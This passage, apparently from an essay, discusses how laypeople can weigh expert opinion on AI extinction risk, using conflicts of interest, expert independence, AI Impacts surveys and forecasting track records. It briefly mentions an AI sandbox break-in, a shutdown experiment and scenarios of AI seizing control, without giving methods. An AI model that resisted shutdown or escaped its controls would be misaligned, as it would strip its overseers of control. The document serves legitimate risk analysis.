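Some interests are less visible because they involve charities and personal relationships. LeCun stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many members who worry about AI. Forlini reports that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Open Philanthropy also paid for the eight-week study of sceptics and worried experts, and employed Carlsmith when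 he wrote his six-premise argument. None of this shows that the study or the argument is wrong. The study reported that the two sides hardly changed their views, and a funder hoping to win people over would have wanted a different result.

### How much an interest should count

An interest weakens testimony the same way the mechanic's job at the repair garage weakened his report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that continuing at full speed is seriously dangerous, and then hears one of three statements. The figures in the table are invented.

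| Statement | Chance of hearing it if there is serious danger | Chance of hearing it if there isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner says AI must slow down | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A chip maker says there is no need to slow down | 80% | 98% | 0.8 | 17% |
| A chip maker says AI must slow down | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |

People would expect the first two speakers to say what they did in almost any case, so their statements hardly change her estimate. The third statement counts for much more because it goes against the speaker's interest. A campaigner who admitted overestimating the danger would deserve similar attention.

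This works only if the reader has identified the interest correctly. If warnings help an AI company sell shares, its chief executive's alarm is closer to the first row, and if they mainly invite costly rules, it is closer to the third. The dispute about marketing is largely about which row applies. Both may apply, since a warning could please investors and alarm legislators at the same time.

Anderson notes that the fossil fuel industry funded a great deal of climate change denial, and that many of the deniers who claimed to be experts had little relevant training. This is a good reason to check who pays an expert. But because funding and lack of expertise often went together, the example can't show how much the money alone changed what people concluded, so readers can't use it to set a standard discount for everyone with an interest.

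The fact that an expert has something to gain also doesn't refute his argument. Ballantyne mentions that manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign, which was a good reason not to take his word. But researchers found out that he was wrong by testing the vitamin. A reader can likewise compare LeCun's point about leaky sandboxes with the published reports on the break-in without worrying about his company. She should still ask his opponents what he has left out, since someone with something to gain can mislead people using only true statements.

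Interests matter most when outsiders can't check the evidence. Hinton compared letting AI companies regulate themselves to letting tobacco companies design the warnings on cigarette packets, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He imagined them printing the warnings in tiny dark grey letters on black. The same worry applies to OpenAI's reassuring statement about its product safeguards. METR did not test those safeguards, and until somebody independent does, a layperson has little more than the company's word.

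## What agreement among experts shows

Any single expert may have something to gain, so a layperson may prefer to ask how many experts agree. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how they came to agree. If four neighbours say that a bridge is closed and each of them drove there this morning, it is almost certainly closed. But if only one drove there and told the other three, the four reports provide about as much evidence as his alone. Experts are independent to the extent that they reached their views themselves rather than by copying each other or a common source.

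### How much a second expert adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose a novice knows that one expert, X, accepts a claim, and then learns that another, Y, accepts it too. In terms of likelihood ratios:

ratio for X and Y = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it is false)

If Y follows X blindly, she agrees with him whether he is right or wrong, so both chances are 100%, the part in brackets equals 1, and her agreement adds no evidence. The result is also 1 if she would agree with X 80% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But if she would agree 90% of the time when X is right and only 45% of the time when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds.

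Goldman describes two ways an expert could catch a colleague's mistakes. The expert might have evidence that doesn't come from the colleague, such as her own experiment. Or she might start from his reasons, look for objections he never considered, and accept the claim only after answering them. So her agreement can still add evidence for a claim she first heard from him.

The table shows what this means for ten experts who all accept a claim. Each expert's acceptance, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the reader initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true.

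| How the ten reached their view | Combined ratio | The reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each worked independently | 1,024 | 99% |
| Nine checked the first one's work a little, each adding a ratio of 1.2 | about 10 | 53% |
| They form three groups, and each group copied a different source | 8 | 47% |
| All ten copied one source | 2 | 18% |

A minority can also outweigh a majority. Suppose eight such experts accept a claim and two reject it. If all ten are independent, the odds favour the claim by 64 to 1. If the eight copied one source and the two worked separately, the odds are 2 to 1 against it. For example, Goldman argues that a novice shouldn't side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their movement's leaders.

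A novice often knows only how many experts hold a view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people are then entitled to assume the experts are independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2006) accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but thinks that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He objects that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of counting experts.

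A copied opinion can be evidence if the copier chose well whom to copy. Suppose two surgeons disagree about an operation, and most of the hospital's nurses go to one of them for their own treatment and believe whatever he tells them. The nurses have no separate evidence about the operation, but they have watched both surgeons work for years. Goldman could reply that these nurses aren't non-discriminating reflectors, since they are more likely to follow a surgeon who is usually right. His formula would still hold, but a layperson would need to ask how followers chose their leader before dismissing the followers' opinions.

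Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people decide one after another and can see what earlier people decided. Suppose ten researchers are asked in turn to sign a letter. Each starts undecided about the letter's claim and has private evidence that either doubles or halves the odds that the claim is true. If the first two sign, the third can infer odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Even if her own evidence points the other way, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour, so she signs, and so does everyone after her for the same reason. Nobody has followed the others blindly, but the ten signatures reflect only two people's evidence. They therefore support the claim at odds of 4 to 1, not the 1,024 to 1 that ten independent signatures would give.

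### How independent are AI experts?

According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, those who backed Coxon's warning in September 2026 included Hubinger at Anthropic, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, and Jason Wolfe at OpenAI. They come from three rival companies, which makes them more independent than three people from one team. But Coxon had worked at two of those companies, and all three spoke up after his post had drawn attention.

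Turner and Wolfe also said different things. Turner wrote that "many researchers believe" they are building something that could kill everyone. He was reporting his colleagues' opinions, so a reader who counts both his statement and those colleagues counts some opinions twice. Wolfe wrote that AI could go poorly for humanity in a number of ways, which is a broader worry than extinction.

Experts can't independently test claims about superintelligence through separate experiments, because nobody has one to experiment on. They can test related claims on today's systems, but on superintelligence itself they mostly add evidence by examining each other's reasoning. Many experts who fear it have had the same teachers and employers, read the same essays and attend the same conferences, and the same is true of sceptics. An expert who fears the danger only because Hinton does, or dismisses it only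 because LeCun does, adds little evidence.

Shared training doesn't determine people's opinions, though. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for related work and still disagree about AI risk. AI experts therefore probably fall in the middle rows of the table, and closer to the bottom when they belong to one research group. A layperson can give more weight to an expert who held a view before it was common among her colleagues, or who has reasons for it that her colleagues don't give. Marcus, for example, became more worried because of Elon Musk's conduct, which has little to do with the usual arguments about what AI systems will want.

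### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys reach people who would never sign a letter or resign in public. The longest-running one is by AI Impacts, whose lists of arguments appeared earlier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, its paper on the 2023 round, covers 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who reused the question in their Harvard survey, report that 1,321 of the researchers answered it and that their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

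The median is the answer in the middle, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. Five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% would produce these same two figures, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A mean so far above the median shows that a minority gave very high answers. The mean suits a reader who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right, since it is the risk she would expect if she adopted one researcher's view at random. The median is better for describing a typical researcher, and a few careless or extreme answers hardly affect it.

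AI Impacts collected the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the median on the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Opinion probably moved less than the doubling suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can then jump from 5% to 10% when few of them change their minds. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the overall median would have been below 10%.

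A median of 10% means that the researcher in the middle thinks extinction is unlikely but the risk is far from negligible. It is easily misread as meaning that a tenth of researchers expect extinction. The median gives a reader reason to raise an estimate of 1% or lower an estimate of 50%.

### Who didn't answer

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey in 2023, and about 10% did in 2024. Using the median answer as an estimate for the whole field assumes that those who replied are similar to those who didn't, however many replied. In the extreme and implausible case that everyone who didn't reply would have answered zero, the median for the field would be zero.

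AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think that the respondents were representative of the researchers invited. The 2023 survey invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers offered payment, so people had reasons to take part other than worry about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, which would make the results slightly too extreme. But people who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk.

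The best evidence comes from researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so campaigners alone can't have produced the result.

This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it also makes the number less impressive as expert opinion. Some respondents had discussed the question a few times at most, and Field's survey also found that many AI researchers were unfamiliar with the basic ideas of AI safety. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable, but argues that they still disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. That seems right, and showing that some researchers are worried requires much less precision than a forecast does.

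Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts draws its names from venues in which, as Portfolio notes, these companies publish less and less. The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they don't show how researchers reacted to the Hugging Face break-in.

### How the question changes the answer

In the 2024 survey, researchers saw a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation would be automatable, they put the 50% date at 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 56 years apart. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. Respondents may have thought of laws, customs and unwilling employers when they read the word "occupation".

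The questions about extinction have given steadier results. In 2023 the medians were 5% or 10% on every version AI Impacts tried. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes in both 2016 and 2022, but notes that another team found 2% with a similar question. A layperson could reasonably conclude that the typical researcher who answers such surveys puts the chance of such outcomes at a few per cent or more, without treating the difference between 5% and 10% as meaningful.

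Asking people to name their main worry gives a very different impression. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because researchers can consider existential risk a serious possibility and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents called false information such as deepfakes a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

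Experts who give similar estimates of risk can also disagree about its causes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the results of the 2016 survey, gives a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents also rated the "intelligence explosion" argument, which holds that AI able to do AI research would quickly lead to far more capable AI. Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

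### Other definitions of an expert

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed a broader group in 2024. According to PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing*, Pew's experts were people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024. Of these experts, 73% thought AI would be good for jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. Portfolio reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years.

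PC Gamer remarks that people who make their living from AI would be expected to like it. That may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts' respondents also work in AI, and they gave extinction a substantial probability. Many people are both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, and according to AI Impacts, nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A newspaper could truthfully report either "Most AI experts are optimistic" or "AI experts fear extinction" about the same people.

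Current and former employees of the leading companies often give higher figures. Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiment described earlier, has published interviews with twelve of them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade itself warns that the group isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's Czech article on the series, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade found people through its contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

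Even these insiders were not all estimating the same thing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no time frame. It also cites a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams' figure and still put the overall risk much lower.

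Definitions of catastrophe vary, as do definitions of expertise. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own, so any agreement in the last round is less independent than agreement in the first.

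### What a signature shows

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to make this easier. More than 300 AI scientists signed it, according to the website of Yudkowsky and Soares' book.

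The signatures show that people in the field, not only outsiders, are concerned about extinction. We can't tell from them what share of AI scientists agrees, because nobody knows how many read the statement and declined to sign, or how large the signatories think the risk is. Someone who puts it at 1% could sign because everybody's life is at stake, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. One signatory may fear an AI with its own goals, while another fears a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. The statement was short enough for all of them to accept, so it drew many signatures, but each one reveals little about what the signatory believes.

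Later letters make more specific requests, but summaries can exaggerate them. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says that a 2026 letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with over 1,250 signatories, "begged the US government to slow down AI development". The passage it quotes is more cautious, saying that the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to control the pace. A person could agree with this without wanting development to slow down now.

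The signatories whom Information Age quotes also emphasise different things. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI described how fast AI has improved at software and mathematics, while Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, warned that society might not be ready for the pace. Their agreement is still informative, because many signatories work for companies that could lose money if development slowed. It is evidence that they want the option of slowing down, but not that they agree about when to use it. AI Impacts' 2024 respondents were divided almost evenly on which speed would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster development, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

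### What missing consensus shows

AI experts disagree about the risk of extinction, and both sides can try to use that disagreement to support their case. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, call it a sign of an immature field. They admit that the disagreement doesn't establish their conclusion and advise readers to judge the arguments instead. But they find it worrying that companies keep making more capable machines while leading scientists disagree about whether those machines will be deadly.

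They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Nearly all of its scientists, they write, would have said that a global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of catastrophe. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the question about nuclear war assumes that the war takes place. The matching question about AI would be whether it would be a catastrophe if a hostile superintelligence seized control. Nearly every AI researcher would presumably say yes, but AI researchers disagree about whether this will happen.

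Using something before the science behind it is mature isn't always dangerous. Bakers managed well with yeast long before anyone understood it. Soares argues that there are no retries with superintelligence. That would make it different from yeast, but only if the first serious failure would be final, which is disputed.

Years of warnings about extinction haven't persuaded most AI researchers, which a sceptic can take as a sign that the case is weak. This would be good evidence if the researchers had studied the case closely and rejected it, but many hadn't, judging by what they told AI Impacts and Field. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study is better support for the sceptic, since its sceptical participants did study the arguments and hardly changed their minds. But the sceptics' case didn't persuade the worried participants either. By the sceptic's reasoning, Hinton's and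 Bengio's continued worry would count against the case for safety, just as LeCun's doubts would count against the case for danger.

A reader can use a likelihood ratio to compare how probable today's disagreement would be if the danger were real with how probable it would be if it weren't. She might say 60% and 80%, because a real danger should have won over somewhat more people. The ratio of 0.75 would lower an initial estimate of 20% to about 16%. Yudkowsky and Soares might reverse the two figures, which would raise it to 25%. Either way, the lack of consensus is weak evidence about the danger itself, but much better evidence that nobody should cite "the experts" as a reason to be very confident.

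Climate science is an example of stronger agreement. Climatologists also share teachers, journals and conferences, and the 97% agreement that Anderson cites would be weaker evidence if they had only read each other's papers. But teams in different countries have measured warming with thermometers, satellites, ocean floats and ice cores, so a mistake in one method wouldn't carry over to the others. The climatologists were also answering an easier question, whether human activity contributes significantly to warming that has already happened. They agree less about how much damage warming will do by the end of the century, which is closer to what AI Impacts asks.

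Climate scientists took decades to agree, and carbon dioxide was warming the planet before they did. AI researchers could reach similar agreement on narrower claims. If teams at rival companies, universities and government institutes separately tested whether more capable models are harder to shut down, and all got the same result, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than another thousand signatures on a public statement.

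## Forecasts: track records and stated probabilities

A layperson can check how often each expert has been right before, which Goldman thought might be the best of his five sources of evidence. Hundreds of people have given probabilities for what AI would do by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. It is harder to judge how much accuracy in forecasting exam scores and company revenues shows about a forecast of extinction.

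### Scoring one forecast

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Three years earlier, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups were badly surprised, the experts a little less so. The Brier score, a measure from 1950, puts a number on the difference:

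Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so lower is better.

| Forecast of a gold medal | Penalty, since it happened | Penalty if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| 50% (somebody with no idea) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% (an enthusiast) | 0.01 | 0.81 |

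When the penalty is the squared error, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks an event has a 20% chance, she can expect an average penalty of 0.16 for saying so, 0.20 for rounding down to zero, and 0.25 for playing safe with 50%.

One event proves little, though. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in every 43 cases, so anyone who makes enough such forecasts will see some of those events happen. The enthusiast has the best score in the table, but may say 90% about everything. The gold medal favours the experts' view of mathematical AI over the other group's by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). That is some evidence, but a reader would want to compare forecasts on many more questions before trusting one group over the other.

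### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They forecast alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

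Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome on four measures. The first three are sets of test questions for language models.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
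| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were four independent tests, multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But a single mistake, underestimating how fast language models in general would improve, could have caused all four misses. So the true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for one question than to the product of all four.

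On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Perhaps the experts tended to expect quick progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

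The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant. The two groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the present trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suit many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, because people's separate errors partly cancel out. Even the median only weakly outperformed the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend rule.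 It also can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as expecting too little of AI.

### From exam scores to extinction

Participants also forecast catastrophe. Rose Hadshar and the institute report the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| AI causes this by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
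| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts put the probability of extinction about eight times higher. The institute tested whether a layperson could settle this disagreement by looking at who had done best on the questions that already have answers. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, none of them statistically significant. The participants with the best records didn't lean consistently towards either side.

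Skill at forecasting may still be useful for judging long-run risk. There were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and the participants differed so little in accuracy that a real link would be hard to detect. For now, though, a layperson can't use a good record on near-term questions to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. She can fairly conclude that the superforecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, and raise their forecasts of those abilities somewhat. But the record doesn't test the separate premise that more able AI would kill people.

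Forecasts about 2100 cannot be scored yet, so the tournament also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say about distant events, in the hope that those who did this well would also be better judges of the events. The median probability of extinction was 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best and 0.24% among the best fifth of experts, both well below the medians for their whole groups. However, that fifth of the experts was only five people, and the superforecasters owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters, which is a different skill from predicting events. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

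Four months of argument hardly changed either group's views, and neither did a later study in which 22 people looked for the roots of their disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for confirming evidence when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who expects the danger to come from much more capable AI should make such forecasts. These people also overestimated how worried the others were, which is stronger evidence because those estimates could be checked.

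### The record since then

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A reader who knew which expert to follow would therefore still face about half the uncertainty. Most of the forecasts also fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

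In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The question defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for AGI's arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because the 2050 date depends on that 80% chance, the typical expert gave AGI about a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050.

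One of the panel's forecasts began to look too low while the survey was still open. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, measures the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. When the survey began on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected the best result by the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with seven months of the year remaining.

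People who expected rapid progress have made mistakes in the other direction. "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025, described AI systems automating AI research and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own predictions, concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

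- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, they had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. One author later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
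- METR's measure for coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the speed in the authors' model but only 0.66 times the speed on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, where the authors did well. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives a less flattering 58–66%. Outsiders still have reason to check the grading, because the descriptive predictions leave more room for generous scoring. The authors call one of these easy, since it was already true when they published it.

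At 65% of the predicted speed, the scenario's leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they move this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both ranges assume that the leap will happen, and the scenario's accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue is not evidence that it will.

An AI Digest survey of 421 people's forecasts for 2025 offers another test of the worried side. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts were almost exact on two of five technical tests, too high on one and too low on two. They expected three leading companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the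 total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Short-term accuracy was again about the same for those who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Cotra, who thought the Hugging Face break-in was more than halfway to a takeover, came third out of the 421. Her ranking is a good reason to take her seriously on how fast AI will improve over the next year, but it supports her opinion about the takeover only so far as that opinion depends on the speed of progress.

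### Choosing the questions and knowing the answers

A track record depends on which questions it includes. Someone who predicts every month that AI won't destroy the world in the next 30 days, or every year that the new models will be better than the old ones, will earn an almost perfect score. Most public experts choose what to predict, and people remember their successes better than their failures. Alice Huang, in *Track Records*, adds that a top scientist may have a poor record because she attempts only the hardest questions.

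Tournament organisers choose the questions, which removes most of this problem if everyone answers all of them. When people answer different questions, a plain average of Brier scores favours whoever got easier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes an adjustment that penalises mistakes on hard questions less and gives less credit for success on easy ones. A layperson comparing two pundits has no such adjustment, but she can check whether both have forecast the same event.

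Tournament organisers have to choose questions that will have clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that these are much tidier than the problems people face in practice, and that superforecasters are a tiny share of a group who volunteered. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that feedback on the accuracy of existential risk forecasts is slow and that good short-term proxies for these risks are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends running more tournaments on events 6 to 24 months away, which would partly help by giving forecasters longer track records, though still only on near-term questions.

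The novice must also be able to tell who was right. Anyone can look up an olympiad result, but many AI forecasts have answers that only experts or companies can supply. The AI Digest survey used OpenAI's own classifications to determine whether a model had become riskier. OpenAI dropped one of the four categories during the year, so nobody could score that forecast. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the panellists vote to settle the panel's AGI question. These are sensible ways to settle a vague question, but they leave the novice relying on experts again, which a track record was supposed to help her avoid.

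Huang shows that track records can mislead even when everybody can see them and nobody disputes the answers. In her computer model, scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each tosses the coin once per round and updates her estimate, some more carelessly than others. In one version, they rank each other by the accuracy of their predictions but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of those with the best records. The second community ended up less accurate, and a high rank in it was a less reliable sign that a scientist was right.

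In the model, as in an information cascade, people settle too early on the opinions of a few, who may only have had a lucky start. The model shows only that this can happen, since real science is far more complicated than tossing a coin. But AI forecasters do read each other's estimates, and a good record is worth most when the forecaster made the predictions before seeing anyone else's.

### What a p(doom) figure leaves out

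Track records can't yet show which p(doom) is right, so a reader has to check what each figure refers to. The figures differ most in the event they cover. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive and a 2.13% chance that it would kill a tenth of humanity, so they could honestly report either number as their p(doom). Hadshar and the institute list these alongside a 10% estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord was estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120, which could happen with billions of people still alive. His estimate therefore doesn't mean he thinks extinction is 26 times as likely as the superforecasters do.

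The period a forecast covers matters nearly as much. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers a decade. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, the total by 2100 would be about 54%. He might well expect the danger to pass sooner, for instance because people learn to control AI, in which case the total would be lower. Readers can compare a ten-year figure with one for the century only if the forecaster explains what they expect after the first ten years.

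A figure also depends on what its author assumes about people's actions and about technology. Some estimates, such as Williams's 70% within three years, assume that governments don't intervene, while others include a guess about future laws. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had earlier put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%. When told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they raised it to 1%, and the experts went from 2% to 6%. Much of the superforecasters' low figure therefore came from doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070, so 0.225% no longer applies for anyone who has since become sure that it will.

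Sometimes it isn't clear what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked forecasters on its LEAP panel to estimate what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The institute first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose it would also be nearly certain that most would not. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

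Even when a forecast specifies the event, the date and the assumptions, a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has studied a danger for years and someone who has just heard of it can both estimate its probability at 20%.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, separates two kinds of uncertainty. Randomness is not knowing which side of a die will come up, and ignorance is not knowing what is on the sides. Probabilities describe randomness well. They often work for computer break-ins, which are common enough to yield statistics. There is no such history for an AI catastrophe, and most of the uncertainty about one is ignorance.

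His example is the die from earlier, which has one star, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Three questions about the next roll sound alike but have different answers:

- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? One side certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6, or 67%. This is Plausibility.
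- How probable is a star? One of the three visible sides has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or 33%.

Unlike the first two answers, the third depends on an assumption about the hidden sides, here that they resemble the visible ones. Someone who instead gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would say 5/12, or 42%.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Then:

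Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

Probability = C ÷ (C + N)

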